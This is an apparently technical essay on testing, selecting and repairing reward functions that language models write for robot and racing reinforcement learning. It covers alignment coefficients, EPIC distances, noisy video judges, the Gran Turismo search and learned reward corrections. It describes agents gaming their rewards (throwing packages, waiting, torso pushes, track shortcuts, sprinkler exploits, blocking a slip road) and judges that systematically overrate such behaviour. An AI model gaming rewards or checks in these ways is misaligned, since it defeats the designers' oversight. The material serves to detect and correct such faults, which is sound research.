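Mixing different kinds of pairs can also hide misaligned success. Suppose a test set for the package task has ten pairs. Eight contrast a delivery with a failure, and two contrast a push with a throw, both of which reach the target. People choose the delivery in the eight pairs and the push in the other two. The reward is 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.98. Thrown packages arrive at step 50 and pushed packages at step 150.

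Every delivery earns more than a failure, so the reward ranks all eight of those pairs correctly. It ranks the other two incorrectly, because a throw earns 0.36 and a push earns 0.05. The coefficient is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6 for the whole set and −1 for the two pairs that matter. Adding 90 more pairs of deliveries and failures would raise the overall coefficient to 0.96, but a throw would still earn more than a push.

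Without discounting, the throw and the push both earn 1, so P is 8, Q is 0 and X₀ is 2. These ties raise the overall coefficient further, to 8 / √(10 × 8), or about 0.89. For the two push–throw pairs alone, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so a designer should also report how many pairs are tied.

A test set therefore needs *same-goal pairs*, two trajectories that both pass the success check and differ only in whether the robot followed the instruction. These pairs also need their own coefficient, because an average over the whole test set can hide the results for them.

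Some tests of generated rewards don't use human preferences. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that tests whether successful trajectories score higher than failed ones. The test needs no human labels because a success check supplies them, but it cannot reveal that a reward favors throwing an object over pushing it, since both count as successes if the object reaches the goal. *PROF* (2025) checks whether expert demonstrations outscore other recorded trajectories and copies with added noise. Noise may make a push clumsier, but it is unlikely to turn it into a well-aimed throw, so the noisy copies probably won't reveal that preference either.

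Sun and colleagues also divide each trajectory's return by its length, so that a failed trajectory does not score higher just because it is longer. Training usually does not make this correction. Suppose the humanoid receives 0.59 per step, as in the earlier package example, and either finishes at step 150 for a bonus of 8 or waits until step 500. With a discount factor of 0.98, the return is about 28.5 for finishing and about 29.5 for waiting. Dividing by length gives 0.19 and 0.06, so the reward function passes the test even though waiting has the higher return in training.

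A set of same-goal pairs should include fast pushes and slow throws, with the package starting in the same place. If every push is slower than every throw, a reward function that merely rewards slowness will get a perfect score. Raters should judge which robot followed the instruction, since they might otherwise prefer the throw for its speed.

Two same-goal pairs can serve as an illustration but are too few for a test, because a reward function that ranked them at random would get both right a quarter of the time. Even a reward function that ranks 20 independent same-goal pairs correctly could plausibly be wrong on 14% of similar pairs.

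### Training a reward on the coefficient

In the Lunar Lander study, participants who received the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore wrote a program that learns the reward from the preferences. It cannot use the coefficient directly, because the coefficient changes only when a pair switches order, so small changes to the weights usually have no effect on it. They replaced the jumps with a smooth curve and called the result Soft-TAC:

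Soft-TAC = average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if people chose the first and −1 if they chose the second. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for a correctly ranked pair and −1 for a wrongly ranked one, so if there are no ties, the average approaches the original coefficient. Training minimises 1 − Soft-TAC, and the experiments used α = 1.

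The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is cross-entropy, which fits the probability formula given earlier for preferences between images. The two losses differ most on pairs where the rejected trajectory has a much higher return than the preferred one. If its return is higher by 3, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is about 0.95 and that of Soft-TAC about 0.01. Training with Soft-TAC therefore changes the reward function very little in response to such a pair, which is useful if somebody mislabelled the pair.

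The same property could cause a problem in the package example. If the eight pairs that compare a delivery with a failure produce a reward that favors fast delivery, that reward may rank throws far above pushes. Soft-TAC would then give the two push–throw pairs very little influence, as if their labels were mistakes. A designer could give same-goal pairs more weight or include more of them.

Muslimani and colleagues trained policies on the learned rewards in four environments. They included two simple simulated robots, Reacher and Hopper, and the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

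| Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher: final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper: final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7: lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

The only statistically significant difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy in the table was in lap time. Both methods did much worse than the default reward on the first three tasks, although the default reward was also the measure of performance for Reacher and Hopper.

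The racing result also shows that rewards with nearly the same coefficient can lead to different lap times. The rewards learned with Soft-TAC scored 0.97 and those learned with cross-entropy 0.965. But Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of about 7 and cross-entropy only 0.5, and the lap times differed by seven seconds. The coefficient measures whether a reward puts trajectories in the right order, but not how far apart it puts them.

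Another racing experiment comes closer to testing how the cars drive. The program used 118 pairs to learn one set of rewards for aggressive driving and another for timid driving. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive cars averaged 24 collisions and the timid ones 1. Some of this difference came from choosing the training checkpoints that best showed each style, but choosing checkpoints the same way under the default reward gave only 9.3 and 4.4 collisions.

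The rewards for timid driving had coefficients of about −0.27, so they disagreed with the preferences more often than they agreed. The program had adjusted only the weights for overtaking and collisions, so the other terms may have dominated the ranking of the recorded races. A low coefficient is a reason to examine a reward more closely, but it does not prove that the reward will train the wrong behaviour.

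### Behaviour that the test set lacks

A more serious limit is that training can produce behaviour that none of the recorded trajectories contain. The first package reward from the Reward Design Agent scored waiting near the target higher than finishing. If the humanoid falls over early in every failed trajectory in the test set, this reward will rank all the deliveries above all the failures and get a coefficient of 1. The test would reveal the incentive to wait only if it included a trajectory in which the humanoid waits.

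Same-goal pairs have this problem too. The revised package reward would probably rank a two-handed push above a throw, but comparing pushes with throws does not test for its remaining loophole, in which the robot pushes with its torso while its hands rest on the box. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable, so a perfect score on a finite set of pairs cannot rule out such loopholes.

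Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories with clearly different behaviour, such as those of partially trained agents that learned from different rewards. In their grid world, 12 such trajectories were often enough. Across 54 reward functions, the coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. But the small and large sets came from the same kinds of agents, so the result shows only that a small sample can replace a larger one. Either could miss some of what a fully trained policy will do. Designers can add recordings of each newly trained policy to the test set, though the next policy may still behave in ways the set doesn't cover.

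Comparing single trajectories can also overlook how reliably a robot performs them. Suppose a successful push earns a reward of 1 and a throw earns 0.95, so the reward ranks the pair correctly. If one push in ten fails and earns nothing, pushing averages 0.90 and training will favour the throw. The coefficient can reveal this if people compare the two policies' typical results, as in the risky driver example, but they then have to watch several episodes of each policy.

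The ranking also depends on the discount factor. Under the earlier reward with a penalty for lost contact, a push that arrives at step 150 ranks above the throw at a discount factor of 0.997 but below it at 0.996, so the same code would score 1 or −1 on such a pair. The test therefore has to use the same discount factor as training, and a designer who later changes it should repeat the test.

### Distances between reward functions

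If a designer already has a trustworthy reward function, a program can compare a new one with it directly, without human preferences. The best-known measure is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first removes the effect of potential-based shaping from both functions. It then computes their rewards for a broad sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of rewards, the distance is

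D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

EPIC offers a guarantee that the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does not. Gleave and colleagues prove that if a reward function is a small EPIC distance from the true reward, a robot that optimises it loses only a limited amount of true return. For the guarantee to hold, the sample must adequately cover the transitions that the best policies under both rewards would produce, including throws in the package example.

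Comparing the reward function directly with the user's preferences can also reveal errors that don't show in the trained robot's behavior. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained robot reaches A and appears to have the right reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot will pursue C, the outcome the user likes least.

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a reward function with the true reward is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". An instruction to push the package does not come with a numerical reward for pushing, and if designers had one, they could train on it. Designers could use the success check as the reference instead, but a reward that copied it would have a distance of 0 and still favour throwing.

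A further problem is that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those they were trained on, where their values may be inaccurate (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022).

When there is no reference reward function, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions by their distance from each other, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. Such agreement is less reassuring when the rewards are generated. Sixteen functions that one language model writes from the same environment code may be very similar because they all lack a term for contact force.

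## Using an alignment check to choose or repair rewards

A search can use a video judge or the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to decide which reward functions to keep, not only to grade the final one. The Reward Design Agent already does this with its subtask scores. Such a check gives the search information about behaviour that a success rate lacks. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring of many policies tends to keep one that the judge has overrated, even if the judge's random errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

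### Picking the best of many with a noisy judge

Suppose the candidates in a search have an average true alignment of 0.50, with a standard deviation σ of 0.10, and the judge adds a random error with a standard deviation ε of 0.10. If both follow normal distributions and the program keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates, then on average

winner's score = 0.50 + c √(σ² + ε²)

winner's true alignment = 0.50 + c σ² / √(σ² + ε²).

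Here c is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for N = 16.

| Candidates | Winner's judge score | Winner's true alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The selected candidate's true alignment rises with the number of candidates, but half of the apparent gain is scoring error. The assumed noise is plausible, since a judge with this much noise ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and the judge in the racing experiment below agreed with human raters 74% of the time.

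Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose one candidate in 50 pushes the package with its torso, and the judge always scores this at 0.95 although its true alignment is 0.20. The chance that a search includes such a policy is 10% with five candidates, 55% with 40, and almost 100% with 400. Since 0.95 beats the typical best score of the other candidates, the largest search will usually return the torso push. Rating each video several times would reduce the random errors but not this one.

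### A racing search without a fitness metric

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues put a judge inside a search for Gran Turismo 7, a racing video game. The game involves no robot, but the instruction combines a goal with a manner, as the package instruction does. The driver has to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". No single number measures that, so the search has no fitness metric. One round works like this:

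1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions from the instruction and a list of the game's variables.
2. A filter computes each function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on preferences from earlier rounds and keeps the best five.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a driver on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of drivers, using video and game data from up to three minutes of driving, and a program turns its choices into a ranking.
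5. A person watches the top driver and comments on it. The comments, the winning reward function and its training statistics go into the next prompt.

Over four rounds, the person watches at most four drivers instead of 20.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues then trained drivers for longer on the final rewards and compared them with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver whose reward function experts had refined by hand. Each driver started last against 19 cars controlled by the game. It counted as finishing last if it spent more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers. Some drivers had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, the same kind of failure as throwing the package, so the off-track limit was necessary.

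| Version | Drivers trained per round | Human comments | Searches whose driver stayed within the limits | Searches whose driver beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | 1 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Language model's descriptions replace the comments | 5 | No | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best driver from the full system averaged 243 m behind the leader, compared with 318 m for GT Sophy and 549 m for a human expert. The system can find rewards that produce a better driver than GT Sophy, although most of its searches did not.

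Without human comments, the judge still chose among five drivers in every round, but seven of the ten searches ended with a driver that exceeded the limits. Only three ended with a driver within the limits, compared with all ten when there were comments, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The version with one reward per round had no judge, and eight of its drivers stayed within the limits. The comments therefore seem to have improved sportsmanship more than the judge's selections did. The experiment does not show whether the judge chose badly or whether the language model's descriptions were less useful than a person's comments. All the comments came from one of the researchers, and an ordinary player's might have been less useful.

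#### How good the judge was

To test the judge, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to label pairs of drivers from ten of the search rounds, using only the videos. Two people agreed on 78.5% of the pairs on average. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 74.1% when it had both video and game data, 71.5% with the data alone and 63.0% with the video alone. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge seems to have got most of its useful information from the game data.

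The 74% is an average over all pairs, so the figure could be lower for the pairs that matter most, such as a clean driver paired with a slightly faster one that cuts corners.

#### Why the filter probably did not help

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tested the filter on up to 400 preferences and found that it needed about 100 before its predictions of which driver the judge would prefer were clearly better than chance. Each round of the search produced ten preferences, so the filter had none in the first round and at most 30 in the last. They conclude that the filter probably contributed little.

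A larger set of preferences would only make the filter better at predicting the judge's choices. If the judge, GPT-4.1, regularly misses corner-cutting, the filter will favour rewards that permit it, and the mistake will affect the next round before any new driver has trained. Labels from people would avoid this problem.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also found that the generated rewards differed mostly in their weights. After a program adjusted the weights, nearly all the rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best one. When they retrained drivers on two of the adjusted rewards, one driver finished higher than before but collided more often, so a reward that closely matches a good one can still lead to more collisions.

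### When reward candidates can be told apart

To save time, the racing search trained each driver for 300 epochs, although a full training run takes 1,500. A reward that looks best after a short run may not be best after a long one. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied this problem on a task where a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet. They compared three rewards at several points during training:

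1. They saved a partly trained policy.
2. They made one copy for each reward, so that all the copies started with the same skills.
3. They trained each copy for another 50 to 400 updates on its own reward.
4. They scored the copies by task success and repeated the comparison to see whether the same reward won again.

A comparison counted as informative if the same reward won at least 75% of the repeats by a margin clearly above zero. At checkpoint 500, the earliest, no comparison met this standard, however long the extra training lasted. At checkpoint 1,000, the comparisons with 200 and 400 updates of extra training did.

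Later comparisons were not always clearer. At checkpoint 1,500, one reward reliably won after 50 or 100 updates, but another reliably won after 400, so even a repeatable result can depend on how long the copies train. On two other tasks, the methods could not be ranked by their scores, because every method reached the maximum peak score at ball balancing and almost nothing succeeded at cube stacking.

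Wu and colleagues suggest switching rewards during training if the comparisons support it. On the cabinet task, using an easier reward for the first 50 epochs raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389 and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163. But results varied so much between the eight runs that the difference in peak scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.305).

They also tested three sets of rewards by choosing a schedule on three training seeds and evaluating it on five others. The early switch was the better choice for the hand-written rewards and one set of generated rewards, but not for the other generated set. A designer therefore cannot assume that one schedule will suit every set.

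The best reward was also harder to identify in larger sets. The comparisons always found it among three or five candidates but only half the time among ten, although it was always in the top three. Those figures may come from very few runs, but they support keeping a shortlist of rewards instead of only the top-ranked one.

Wu and colleagues scored the copies by task success, so their comparisons would not distinguish a push from a throw. An alignment score could replace the success score, but the same problem would arise early in training. Until a humanoid can reach the package, its behavior doesn't show whether its reward will teach it to push or to throw.

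### Correcting a reward instead of replacing it

A reward function with eleven sensible terms and one bad incentive may not need replacing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original function and add a learned correction:

repaired reward = original reward + g(s, a, s′).

The correction g is a small neural network that depends on the current state, the action and the next state. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, needs a *reference policy* for comparison, such as one that has learned from a few demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

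1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask people which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Fit a new correction to all the preferences so far.

Many different corrections could satisfy the same preferences. Take the reward of 1 on delivery with a discount factor of 0.98, under which a throw earns 0.36 and a push earns 0.05. If people prefer the push, the program can raise the push's return, lower the throw's, or do both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer it towards lowering the throw with this loss:

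L = L_pref + λ₁ · A + λ₂ · B

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss for preferences. A is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly, where g(τ) is the total discounted correction along a trajectory. A discourages changes where none seem necessary. B is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory in each wrongly ranked pair. Raising the push's return is therefore penalized, but lowering the throw's is not. To reverse the ranking, the program has to lower the throw's return by more than 0.31. The network can do this only if the state contains something that distinguishes the throw, such as the package's height or speed.

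The penalties fade as training continues, so the program can eventually raise rewards that were too low.

#### Why lowering works better than raising

In one test environment, an agent has to water tomatoes on a small grid. The original reward is faulty because visiting a sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only a few of them. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left out the two penalties, the program gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did. The agent learned to copy that policy and did not look for tomatoes elsewhere. When the sprinkler's reward was lowered instead, the agent was free to find them.

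The reference policy matters too. An alternative method without one compared only recordings of the policy that was already exploiting the sprinkler, so it learned a lot about the tomatoes along the route to the sprinkler and almost nothing about the others.

#### What the tests showed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the grid and simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. None of these four environments was a robot task. In the traffic task, the original reward was average speed, and the automated cars learned to block a slip road so that no other cars could join and slow the traffic down.

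In all four environments, the repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy. They also matched or beat the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch. In every environment except the traffic task, additional runs confirmed a statistically significant advantage over every alternative in at least one round.

The preferences came from the true reward with random noise added, not from people. The grid and traffic tasks used 361 comparisons per round, the insulin task 1,521 and the pandemic task 6,241. At 30 seconds each, 361 comparisons would take a person three hours, and 6,241 would take 52 hours. The work might take less time in practice, because the 361 pairs come from only 38 recordings, which a person could rank directly.

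A video judge could save people this work, but its accuracy matters. In the grid, performance fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise setting, which means that a pair previously labeled correctly 90% of the time is labeled correctly only 75% of the time. The racing judge's 74% agreement is an average over easy and hard pairs, so it isn't directly comparable to that 75%, but the figures are close enough that it is worth testing a judge before relying on it for repairs.

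The repairs had other limits. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so removing one incentive did not make the reward safe to optimise indefinitely. In the grid, the method did not recover near-optimal performance when the original reward was a random neural network; it needs to start from a reward that is already partly right.

#### What the guarantee covers

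Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The argument has three steps:

1. The trained policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so none of its trajectories ranks below a reference trajectory.
2. The repaired reward agrees with the raters on every pair that they compared.
3. The raters therefore never prefer the reference trajectory.

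This result requires raters who make no mistakes, comparisons between all the trajectories the two policies can produce, and training that finds the best policy. The raters must also judge by *regret*, the value lost by each decision compared with the best one available. The experiments did not meet all these conditions. A separate result limits the total loss over many rounds, but it assumes a simpler form of reward and an extra exploration step that the main experiments did not use.

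Even if all the conditions hold, doing as well as the reference policy may not be enough. If the reference humanoid falls over before reaching the package, people will probably prefer the throw. The original reward also ranks the throw higher, so the program makes no correction. In the tests, a reference policy with random behaviour worked about as well as a sensible one. This may not hold for the package task, where the comparison needs at least some careful pushes.

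### What each method needs

The easiest option is to state the requirement before the language model writes any code. *DrEureka* (2024), which used language models to help move policies from simulation to real robots, added safety instructions to its prompts. For a walking robot, it asked for steady, stable movement with minimal changes between actions. For a robot that balanced on a ball, it prioritized safety, robustness and feasibility over performance. *DrEureka* attributes the walking robot's natural gaits to these instructions.

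Another prompt specified that a cube should rotate at about 0.25 radians per second "for safety" but could rotate faster. A reward function can follow this literally without penalising speed. Safety wording can lead a model to add a smoothness term, but someone still has to check the trained robot.

| Method | What it needs | Faults it can reach | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety wording in the prompt | Someone who names the requirement in advance | Requirements that the available variables can express | Terms that are present but ineffective |
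| Filtering by preferences | About 100 labelled pairs in the racing test, but no training | Wrong rankings of recorded behaviour | Behaviour that nobody has recorded |
| Video judge with human comments | Many training runs and a person in every round | Visible faults in the winning policy | Good candidates that the judge rejected |
| Comparing copies during training | A partly trained policy and extra training for each reward | Rewards that help only early or late in training | Anything that the score ignores |
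| Learned correction | A reference policy, hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and new training in every round | Behaviour that earns too much reward and looks worse than the reference | Faults that the reference policy shares |

Training can require a lot of computing. A full GT Sophy training run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, the 20 short runs in one racing search would take about 40 days if done one after another, although several could run at once with more equipment.

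A learned correction looks promising for the thrown package if the designer has a reference policy that pushes the package, even slowly or unreliably. Without such a policy, a few human comments may be a better start, because a person who sees the throw can ask for a push instead.

### Keeping one check out of the search

Whichever method a designer uses, the final score should come from a check that did not influence the search. In the first calculation, the best of 16 candidates had a judge score of 0.75 but a true alignment of 0.62. A second judge with independent errors would score it 0.62 on average. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge's average score would be 0.69, which would reveal only half of the overestimate. The Reward Design Agent uses separate models for design and grading, but these may be closer to the correlated case.

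Testing the chosen reward on new episodes or held-out training seeds, as Wu and colleagues did, guards against picking a reward that scored well by luck, but not against an error that the same alignment check makes every time.

The racing experiment shows the value of evaluating results with a measurement that the search doesn't use. The search chose drivers by GPT-4.1's preferences, while the final evaluation used fixed limits on contact and off-track time. Those limits showed that seven of the ten searches without human comments ended badly. For the package, the equivalent could be the share of the box's movement during which both hands touch it, as long as the search did not use this number to select or revise rewards.

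People who watch a sample of runs can catch faults that no existing measurement detects. If they watch 60 randomly chosen deliveries by the final policy and see no throws, the true share of throws is probably below 5%. The raters should not know which reward produced each video, and the designer should decide on the sample before seeing any results. If the policy fails and the designer uses the ratings to revise the reward, the next policy needs a new sample, because the old ratings have become part of the search for a reward.
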